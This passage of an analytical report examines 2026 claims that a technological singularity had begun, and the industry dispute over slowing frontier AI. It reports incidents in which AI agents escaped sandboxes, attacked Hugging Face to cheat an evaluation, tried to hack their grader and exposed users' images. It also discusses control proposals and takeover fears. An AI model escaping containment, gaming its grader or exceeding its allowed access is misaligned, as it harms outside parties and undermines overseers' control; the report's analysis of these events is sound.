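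### Altman, Musk and an escaped agent

Altman and Musk made their remarks in July, just after an incident at OpenAI. An agent running on two of the company's models broke out of its sandbox, an isolated testing environment. It reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. Musk was replying to a post that mentioned the attack.

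Quiroz-Gutierrez thought the incident made it easy to see why Altman might have a point. The remarks he quotes from Altman, however, are about how far away superintelligence had seemed ten years earlier, when Altman and his colleagues talked about it over lunch without expecting to see it. Altman added that for the first time in more than a decade he was thinking about what to do next.

The incident shows that an agent can find a route its developers did not foresee, which matters a great deal for safety but is little evidence about the speed of progress. An AI system could escape from a sandbox while science carried on at its usual pace, and a singularity in the sense of accelerating change could happen even if AI were perfectly obedient.

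### Stripe's new businesses

Stripe, which does not train frontier models, processes payments for more than five million businesses, so it can see early when people start more companies. In Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote* (2026), a speaker at its 29 April conference called the date "day 119, the singularity" and admitted to being "a bit tongue in cheek", "but only a bit". In August the company repeated the claim in a letter to investors, which Axios published with Primack and Lawler's *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (2026).

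In the letter, Stripe (2026) called the singularity "a fuzzy and perhaps already overworked term" and kept its distance from "millenarian forecasts". Its founders had simply seen "a large inflection in long-run trends" and decided to take it seriously. They gave Fortune these figures for the period since January:

- The number of companies that people incorporated through Atlas, Stripe's service for setting up a Delaware corporation, more than doubled.
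- New sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% on the year before, the biggest jump the company had seen.
- The median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50% more than the median business of 2025 had at the same stage.

The median rose, although newcomers should have lowered it if AI had merely tempted a lot of people to try out a business idea. But the mix of businesses may also have changed. If AI start-ups grow faster than other companies and made up more of the 2026 group, the median could rise even if no type of business was doing better than before.

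Stripe also acknowledges that its customers are not a fair sample of the economy, because innovative businesses are more likely to choose it. Its net revenue grew 41% in the first half of 2026, almost twice as fast as that of its rival Adyen, according to the newsletter Fintech Brain Food. Some of Stripe's growth may therefore reflect its own success rather than growth in the wider economy. Some of the change also began before 1 January 2026, since Stripe had already described the companies that joined in 2025 as its best group yet.

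Official data show the same trend as Stripe's, but less dramatically. Kahn cites an analysis of US Census Bureau figures by the Nasdaq Economic Institute, which found that the number of one-person firms had risen by 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger ones stayed roughly flat. The institute says this is because AI agents let one person do work that used to require employees. This looks like fast adoption of a useful tool, though neither set of figures measures scientific progress. Some of the growth may also be churn, because sign-ups count businesses that open but not those that close.

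Stripe's definition is also easy to satisfy. The chart it showed in April has an earlier jump in new businesses, at the start of the pandemic, and the number never returned to its old level. That jump was also a large inflection in a long-run trend, but it had nothing to do with superhuman intelligence. The commentary *The silicon god delusion* criticized Stripe's leaders for stating woolly notions "with axiomatic certainty". The criticism of vagueness is fair, but the charge of certainty is less so, because they also wrote that nobody could know in detail how AI would reshape the world.

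### Clark's lecture to the IMF

Clark made the most ambitious claim, in a lecture on 17 October to economists, bankers and officials at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank in Bangkok. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) quotes Vinge's 1993 paper and defines the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. Clark believed that 2026 had brought "convincing evidence" that it had begun.

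He started from a well-known problem. For about fifty years, most countries have employed more and more researchers while each researcher's output has fallen, as if ideas were getting harder to find. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), a working paper by Anthropic's economists, Korinek, Jones and colleagues, models this for the US economy. Without AI, the stock of ideas in the model grows by 1.67% a year, and research spending has to grow 2.86 times as fast, or about 4.8% a year, to maintain that rate. If research spending stopped growing, progress would slow down.

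Clark argued that AI could reverse this decline because it can do some of the researchers' work. His examples vary in strength:

- In mathematics, AI systems had produced solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Jacobian conjecture and several of Paul Erdős's problems, and had often supplied the core insight.
- In biology, researchers had used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find candidate drugs. Drugs that AI had largely designed were already in trials.
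- In robotics, AI systems could increasingly operate laboratory equipment by themselves.
- At Anthropic, researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

The acceleration in mathematics is real, and in this one field people are struggling to keep up in exactly the sense Clark meant. Kahn reports that in October OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on more than 370 open problems, and that mathematicians may need months or years to work through the proofs.

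But mathematics has fewer physical bottlenecks than any other science, because a proof needs no cell cultures or patients. A drug in a trial has not yet been shown to work, and the trial takes about as long whoever designed the molecule. The figure for code measures how much researchers write rather than how much they discover. Higher research productivity across science would mean more useful discoveries for the same effort, and Clark gave no figure for that. He called these "the first signs", which is a fair description of the evidence and a much weaker claim than "the singularity is here".

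In the second part of Vinge's definition, intelligent machines create still more intelligent ones at an ever faster pace. Clark said in Bangkok that AI was contributing to its own development. But in a public conversation in New York, he said that, if pressed, he would name 2028 as the date for recursive self-improvement, according to Wisdom of Crowds' *Anthropic's Jack Clark*. By that forecast, the most distinctive part of Vinge's singularity was still about two years away.

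### The $44 trillion economy

Clark also said that American GDP, then a little over $30 trillion, could reach $44 trillion by 2030, and conceded that this sounded extravagant. The forecast assumed continued technical progress, according to *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), a report of the lecture by the Chinese news agency 财联社.

The number matches the highest of three scenarios in the working paper. Korinek and colleagues treat the economy as a collection of tasks. For each scenario, they assume how many of those tasks AI can affect by 2030, how often people use it for those tasks, and how much it raises productivity when they do.

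| In the US by 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those that people do with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain in productivity where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that it does without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
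| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Extra ideas from faster research | 0.07% | 0.20% | 0.61% |

The effect on GDP is twenty times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one because the model multiplies three assumptions, each of which is higher in the extreme scenario. The first is 2.5 times as high, the second 3 times and the third about 2.7 times on the logarithmic scale the model uses. Someone can therefore reach the extreme scenario by being fairly optimistic about all three.

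Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of tasks and that people used it for a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all the work in the economy. In the extreme scenario, that share reaches 30% by the start of 2030. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language version of the paper to which Clark gave direction, says this would probably take rapid adoption and AI systems that improve themselves, which is a much stronger condition than continued progress.

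In the paper's extreme scenario, American GDP grows by 49% between 2024 and 2030. It would grow by almost 13% without AI, so AI makes output in 2030 about 32% higher. Cailian Press (财联社) reported that AI could raise American output by nearly 50%, which counts all of the growth as AI's effect. The economists attach no probability to any of the scenarios, and the paper does not necessarily represent Anthropic's views.

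The last row of the table is awkward for Clark's argument, because his lecture was about AI accelerating science and faster science contributes almost nothing to the $44 trillion. Nearly all of it comes from AI doing office work that people do now. In the model, physical tasks such as experiments still hold up research, and extra ideas take longer than four years to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues call the small effect surprising and say it is probably too low, because they left out some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other. For the same reason, their model cannot produce a singularity, whatever numbers someone enters. Several outside economists commented on a draft, and more than one thought it underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress. Others considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment.

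When Clark spoke, economic data could not yet show which of the three scenarios was correct. All three start from the same estimates for mid-2026, and almost all the divergence comes after 2027. Anton Korinek, the lead author, expects to see within a year or two how quickly AI's abilities and use are growing, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

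Charles Jones, one of Korinek's co-authors, gives a reason to expect less. He notes in slides on an IMF website that 150 years of automation, from electricity to smartphones, never made American incomes grow faster than about 2% a year. Perhaps each great invention only kept growth from slowing, in which case AI might do the same for a while. Hassabis finds this attitude exasperating. He told his Stanford audience that economists keep asking where AI is in the GDP figures when they should be planning for something with ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, arriving ten times faster. But he offered no calculation for that comparison, and economists are right to look for AI in the GDP figures when the claim is that the whole economy has already changed.

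### Do people still set the goals?

The most common objection is that AI still works on what people tell it to. Brian Jackson, the analyst who rejected Altman's claim, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that even the agent that attacked Hugging Face was trying to complete a task people had assigned, and that OpenAI was able to shut it down. Hassabis had set a similar standard at Davos. He said AI would have to come up with breakthrough conjectures of its own, which he considered much harder than proving other people's.

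The mathematics of 2026 does not refute this. Most of the celebrated results answer questions that mathematicians had asked, some of them decades ago. But the human contribution can be very small and still count as setting the goal, and it has been shrinking. Clark, in *Huawei kernel benchmarks; airborne drone detection*, and other issues of his newsletter, describes several cases from the autumn:

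- A researcher at the safety start-up Resolution worked with agents on a 112-page plan for turning a famous theorem in geometry into a form that a computer can check. Agents then carried it out in about a week, writing some 600,000 lines at an estimated cost of $135,000.
- At the start-up Mirendil, one person trained a competitive language model from scratch in three and a half months, with less than $10 million of computing power. Clark thinks this would have taken a team of ten or more a year earlier.
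- In a test called FrontierML, agents receive money to spend on data and computing power for 21 machine-learning tasks. With $200 a task, a human researcher improved the average score by 66.1 points and the best AI system by 58.8.
- ProgramBench asks AI to rebuild existing software from the finished program and its documentation. Every model scored zero when the test came out in May. Within months Claude Opus 5.5 fully rebuilt 18.5% of the programs.

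Clark already believed that the singularity had begun when he chose these cases for his newsletter, so they are not a representative sample. Mirendil wrote that it did not think anyone had reached "fully autonomous recursive self-improvement yet". The cases still show AI research getting cheaper and faster, which would happen both in the early stages of Good's feedback loop and with an ordinary boost to productivity. Only the results of the next few rounds of improvement can show which is happening.

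The strength of Jackson's objection depends on what "singularity" means. It is strong against the claim that machines have taken over, but Altman and Clark did not claim that. Clark told his audience that AI was still under human control, though he thought only a few years remained to build safeguards. The objection is much weaker against a claim about speed, because people can still set the goals when the work goes faster, as when a mathematician picks a problem in the morning and has a proof by evening.

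LeCun repeated at Davos that language models couldn't deal with the physical world, and said this was why nobody had a domestic robot. The year's results fit this quite well. AI advanced fastest in mathematics and software, where it can work entirely with symbols, and Clark's evidence is weakest for work that requires handling cells or materials.

### The companies missing from the list

None of the executives Kahn lists works for Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Amazon, Apple or IBM. Of these companies, Nvidia came closest to agreeing with them. Huang said that AGI had arrived, but he denied that self-improving AI would run out of control.

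The best-known statements by leaders of the other five companies, including Krishna's doubts about AGI and Zuckerberg's remark about glimpsing self-improving AI, date from 2025. None of them said that a singularity had begun. But they spoke before AI produced the mathematical results that Clark relied on, so their remarks are poor evidence of what they thought by November 2026.

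## September–December 2026: the dispute over slowing AI development

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition made it hard for any of them to slow down alone. Supporters included Sutskever and Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta had made chief scientist of its superintelligence division in 2025. The employees wanted the option of a slowdown, but by mid-September Amodei, Altman and Musk were calling for an actual one, which Zuckerberg and Huang opposed.

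### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that he was leaving the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. In his view, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

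The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The estimate is a personal judgement that no experiment could confirm. His remark about the missing plan carries more weight, because making one is his job. Unlike Coxon, he stayed in his post.

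Coxon's post drew 104 million views, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026). Executives began calling for a slowdown within days, but their discussions had started before the resignation. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in mid-September that the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

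### Amodei's three steps

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had, he said, been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face in July. By his account, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

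Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense. The models of that time could not deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little from them about controlling models that could. Current models show many of the faults that worry him. He believed another year or two to study them, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

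He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, roughly the access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
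3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that they comply.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI made the same commitment. The other two steps partly depend on the first, because a company that agrees to a limit needs to know whether its rivals are observing it. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. He did not want anyone to stop training models.

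Huamani (2026) collected the reactions for the Associated Press in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. He had already proposed a standards body, probably funded by the industry and modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Musk doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was safe to release. He suggested giving competitors a week or two to test it, because they would have an incentive to find its faults. But competitors might also exaggerate those faults to their own advantage, which is an argument for using evaluators who do not sell a rival product.

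### How OpenAI's proposals differ

OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory national rules a few days before Amodei's essay. The proposed rules included testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) treated this as a reversal, and Altman had argued earlier that regulation would hinder AI companies. He now wrote that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

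Altman also wanted an agreement between the United States and China, according to *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026). Later in September, shortly before Altman was due to address the United Nations, OpenAI proposed a US-led global coalition on AI safety, according to *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026).

The two companies wanted much the same things but differed over state AI laws. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was helping to fund a political group that wants federal law to override them, according to Stan's *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026). Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas. OpenAI said in September that it would continue to support some state safety laws, which is in tension with Brockman's donations.

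A deeper difference appeared on 30 November, when Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The two argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Solving alignment and security would weaken Amodei's case for slowing down, which rests on the claim that both are lagging behind, but not OpenAI's case for a limit.

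But OpenAI's November proposal is hard to apply. It includes no way to enforce its limits and no role for governments, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026) noted, citing TechCrunch. Yet OpenAI had asked Congress for binding rules in September. OpenAI suggested perplexity as a possible measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and equals *e* raised to the power of the loss used in the scaling laws. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses much of what models gain by reasoning before they answer. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more capable.

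OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September after a series of security incidents, though pausing put it at a real disadvantage to competitors. In one incident, an agent practising search tasks found a gap in its internet restrictions, reached public chatbot services and exposed users' images.

### Why Nvidia and Meta objected

Huang's "0% chance" answered predictions that AI would end the world by 2030. In the CBS interview that Hong describes, he called safety concerns legitimate but the warnings of catastrophe unscientific and irresponsible. He sees safety as an engineering problem and thinks companies should assign more engineers to it instead of frightening the public. He also thinks that the market already makes companies pace themselves, because they have to release something customers will want, and that existing law can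 deal with companies that cause harm.

These reasons do not show that the probability is zero. Weak evidence for a catastrophe leaves its probability uncertain, and engineers would have nothing to work on if there were no danger. The argument from the market also does not apply to harm done before customers have an unsafe product to reject. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

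Huang also said the other companies were "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have." Anthropic's published position mostly contradicts this. Amodei wrote in November that complying with new AI rules should not protect a company from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). However, Huang has a point about Amodei's second step. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, so companies that want to limit progress together might well need an exemption. The companies' warnings could still be true even if they are self-interested.

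Zuckerberg objected to coordination for a different reason. He wrote that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely, and can slow down by itself if it needs to. Companies already face significant liability if their models cause harm.

Coxon's account contradicts this, since he described people at the labs who saw the danger and kept going because of their rivals. The events of the autumn partly support both views. OpenAI paused its strongest models without waiting for anyone, and Anthropic later delayed one, so companies can slow down alone, but neither stopped for long. Liability also works badly for the largest risks, because no company could pay for the damage Amodei feared from a hijacked internet, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

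Microsoft took a position between the two camps. Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators, but he wanted other countries, other parts of the industry and academics to be involved, rather than a handful of companies controlling the process. Suleyman shared the aim of developing advanced AI safely, but complained that Anthropic encourages people to think of Claude as humanlike, which he believed makes such a system harder to control.

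*AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were "far less keen" on a slowdown than the western frontier developers. The proposed rules would probably disadvantage them. If evaluators find a fault, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or stop them from using it for AI research. A strict rule could therefore amount to a ban on publishing the most capable models.

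### Three separate disagreements

People who argue about slowing AI may disagree about whether very capable AI is near, whether it is dangerous, or whether companies can manage it without outside rules or coordination. The table gives each company's position as its leaders have described it, though some of their statements about timing date from 2024 or 2025.

| Company | Is very capable AI near? | Is it dangerous? | Can companies manage it alone? |
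| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes, perhaps by 2027 | Yes, possibly catastrophic | No, it needs laws and international talks |
| OpenAI | Yes, with an automated AI researcher planned for 2028 | Yes, even if perfectly aligned | No, but they can start without a law |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, around 2030 | Yes | No, it needs a standards body |
| SpaceXAI (Musk) | Yes, the singularity has begun | Yes | Together perhaps, by testing one another's models |
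| Microsoft | Plausibly, within three to ten years of 2024 | Yes, unless people keep control | No, and a few leading labs should not decide |
| Meta | Yes, superintelligence is in sight | There are risks, but companies have reason to prevent them | Yes, each by itself |
| Nvidia | AGI is here, but "god AI" is out of reach | It needs engineering, but will not end the world by 2030 | Yes, under existing law |
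| IBM | No, current technology has at most a 1% chance of reaching AGI | No clear position | No clear position |
| Amazon and Apple | No clear position | No clear position | No clear position |

Meta and Anthropic have similar forecasts but opposing policies. A short timeline makes the question of how to control AI urgent, but it doesn't determine who should answer it. Someone who thinks AGI is 30 years away could still support outside evaluators, because models that attack other companies' computers are already a problem.

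The clearest division is over the third question, but even there, people who doubt that companies can manage alone disagree about who should supervise them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted Amodei's point that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objected to giving him so much say over the solution while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The American government is the obvious alternative supervisor, but in September President Trump rejected calls for more regulation, saying existing criminal and civil law was enough.

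### Anthropic's delay

In his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still opposed a complete pause. He thought a pause was infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology's benefits are large, and he believed it could be built safely. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block the training or use of models that pose an unacceptable risk.

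The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, which Amodei describes as a spectrum. At one end, AI writes code for filtering training data, as it has done for years. At the other, each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. He thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should attempt it. To stop companies short of that point, he suggested that they wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.

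Anthropic took three steps of its own:

- It moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then, as Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, reported.
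- It paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable AI.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate how much delay these measures would cause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay is so short because Anthropic's other research continues. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used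 the same group's model to estimate how the waiting periods would affect when superintelligence arrives.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
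| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months |

A waiting period can delay a milestone by more than its own length because it applies again to each new model. Its effect is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock estimate that each day of a 60-day wait delays a milestone by 2.1 days. At that rate, gaining one year would take a wait of about 174 days, nearly twice the longest wait he proposed.

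All these figures come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, and Lifland says the waiting periods are highly uncertain. The figures also measure only lost time, but six weeks of work by an extra hundred people could improve security whether or not it postpones anything. Still, the estimates show that delaying one training run is very different from slowing AI research.

Lifland welcomed the waiting period as practice for longer ones. His group favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Under its proposal, if China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown at home would not be enough. The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher. In September he had compared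 Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

Amodei answers such critics with what he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose the company for that reason. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front for this to work well, which also speeds up the race to superintelligence. Investors did not treat the delay as a serious setback. Anthropic's share price jumped on the news, eleven days after the company first sold shares to the public, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause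 on the release of its next AI model*.

### Handing decisions to AI

A few days before the delay, another argument began, over whether people should let superintelligent AI make decisions for them even if it is safe. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should.

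The reasoning resembles a common argument for self-driving cars. Once statistics show that a machine drives more safely than people, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths. If AI also becomes better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide begins to look irrational, or even unethical.

Mills linked this view to several of Amodei's past remarks. In February, Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. But he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

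Leaders of rival companies defended human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Anthropic replied that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

How much political control people give up depends on what they hand over to AI. A society can let AI perform surgery and still vote on how hospitals are run, so Amodei's remark about life-critical cases does not amount to giving up that control. The economy described in his 2024 essay comes closer, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he offered that economy only as a possibility, and the views of some employees are not necessarily his.

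Wang and Altman did not say which decisions people should keep making. Keeping all of them would mean opposing self-driving cars, and would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's goal of a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

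## Companies in China, Japan and Europe

Nearly all the companies compared so far are American, so their disagreement might come from American investors or politics. China is the best place to check this, because its AI companies operate under one government and face the same American limits on chip sales. They disagree about AGI too. Japan has one of the industry's longest-standing believers in the singularity, and France has one of its bluntest sceptics.

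### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng made his fortune from High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that trades by algorithm. When he founded DeepSeek in 2023, he told 暗涌Waves in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that its models had no direct connection with finance. He said his team wanted a harder problem, and AGI was probably one of the hardest. He suspected that human thought is essentially a linguistic process, which would mean AGI could grow out of language models, though LeCun believes nearly the opposite. A year later, in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said AGI might take two, five or ten years but would come within our lifetimes.

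Liang Wenfeng's fullest statement comes from a leaked record of his four-hour meeting with outside investors in DeepSeek, which he has not confirmed. The company raised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in 2026, 40% of it from Liang himself and the rest from outside investors. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* translates parts of the record.

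Liang thinks the main thing missing is continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training. He told the investors that nobody had found a method that works. Once someone does, he expects AI to speed up research so much that general intelligence will follow easily. DeepSeek already wants each new model to be useful to its own researchers first, so that they can build the next one faster. When an investor asked whether AGI would have a critical point, he said it would not, but that progress would be "non-linear" because AI accelerates AI research. He therefore accepts Good's feedback loop but does not expect the singularity to begin at a particular moment.

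The meeting was a sales pitch, but Liang said that model companies could not expect windfall profits because too many of them compete, and that half of his core researchers were labelling data. Someone exaggerating the prospects of AGI to raise money would probably have left these points out, and his own 20 billion yuan also suggests that he is sincere. Still, he thought that selling access to existing models could support a listed company if progress stopped. The dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

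### Alibaba's three stages

Alibaba, which runs online shops and China's largest cloud computing business, came to the subject later. In a 2024 speech published by Alibaba Cloud, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the world was still in the early stages of a transformation by AGI. In September 2025 he called AGI inevitable and treated it as a step towards superintelligence. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* has the full speech, in which he described three stages:

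1. AI learns from people, mainly from the text they have put on the internet.
2. AI assists people by using tools and carrying out tasks. Wu placed the present here, and thought that better coding would let agents take on longer and harder work.
3. AI improves itself and surpasses people. Wu thinks this requires raw data from the physical world, because AI now learns mostly from what people have already summarised. A model with all the data from a company's cars, for example, might design a better car than one that has only read customer surveys. It also requires models that can build their own training systems and upgrade their own designs.

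He said that "once that singularity is crossed," humanity will effectively press the accelerator. He thus uses "singularity" to mean the start of self-improvement, and he gave no date for it. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025) describes the speech as the first serious promotion of superintelligence by a major Chinese technology company.

Wu also had a cloud business to promote. He predicted that only five or six "super AI clouds" would survive worldwide, and promised to invest 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) in AI infrastructure over three years. He expected the energy use of Alibaba's data centres to grow tenfold between 2022 and 2032, or about 26% a year. In the same speech he said that token use was doubling every two or three months, which is at least sixteenfold growth a year. More efficient chips and models can account for part of the difference, but a cloud company could easily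 adopt the same energy plan without expecting superintelligence.

By November 2025 Wu was calling the middle stage "AGI", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported from a conference in Wuzhen. Two months earlier he had said that AI was currently in that stage, so the new label implies that the AGI era had already begun.

### Zhipu and Moonshot

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University. In September 2025, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, expected AI to surpass people only in some respects by 2030 and considered superintelligence too vague an idea to put a date on, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China’s Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030* (2025).

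Within a year, the company was planning for AI that improves itself. In July 2026 Tang Jie, its co-founder and chief scientist, told staff to focus for two years on long tasks, systems of autonomous agents, "full self-training" and safety governance, according to 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026).

Two months later Zhipu defined self-training in a Hong Kong stock exchange filing, summarised in 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*. The next model will train in an environment built by the previous one. Models will generate and check much of the training data, agents will create new tasks and the programs that grade them, and the model will help optimise the software it runs on. Zhipu was raising about HK$39 billion ($5 billion) and assigned 60% of it to this work, the next model itself and the computing power to train and run it, so the figure doesn't show how much Zhipu plans to spend on self-improvement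 alone.

Tang soon reported a small result. Zhipu moved a model, GLM-5.3-Flash, onto more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips in two weeks, and the amount of work the system could handle rose 3.2 times. An agent running on a related Zhipu model found bottlenecks, proposed fixes and wrote some of the code. Tang called this an early form of self-improvement that was still far from the real thing, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* (2026). His caution is justified, because software that has just moved to unfamiliar chips can usually be improved a lot, and Zhipu did not report how much its engineers would have achieved without the agent.

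Zhipu also had a reason to sound ambitious, because it was selling new shares at HK$714 each, 55% less than in July. But *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang also thought self-improvement would create new risks for human oversight.

Moonshot AI, which Yang Zhilin founded in Beijing in 2023, also names AGI as its goal. Its Kimi K3 model ranked fourth among 189 models that the testing company Artificial Analysis compared, according to Zhou Li's *从技术变革到全球治理* (2026).

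### Baidu and Tencent

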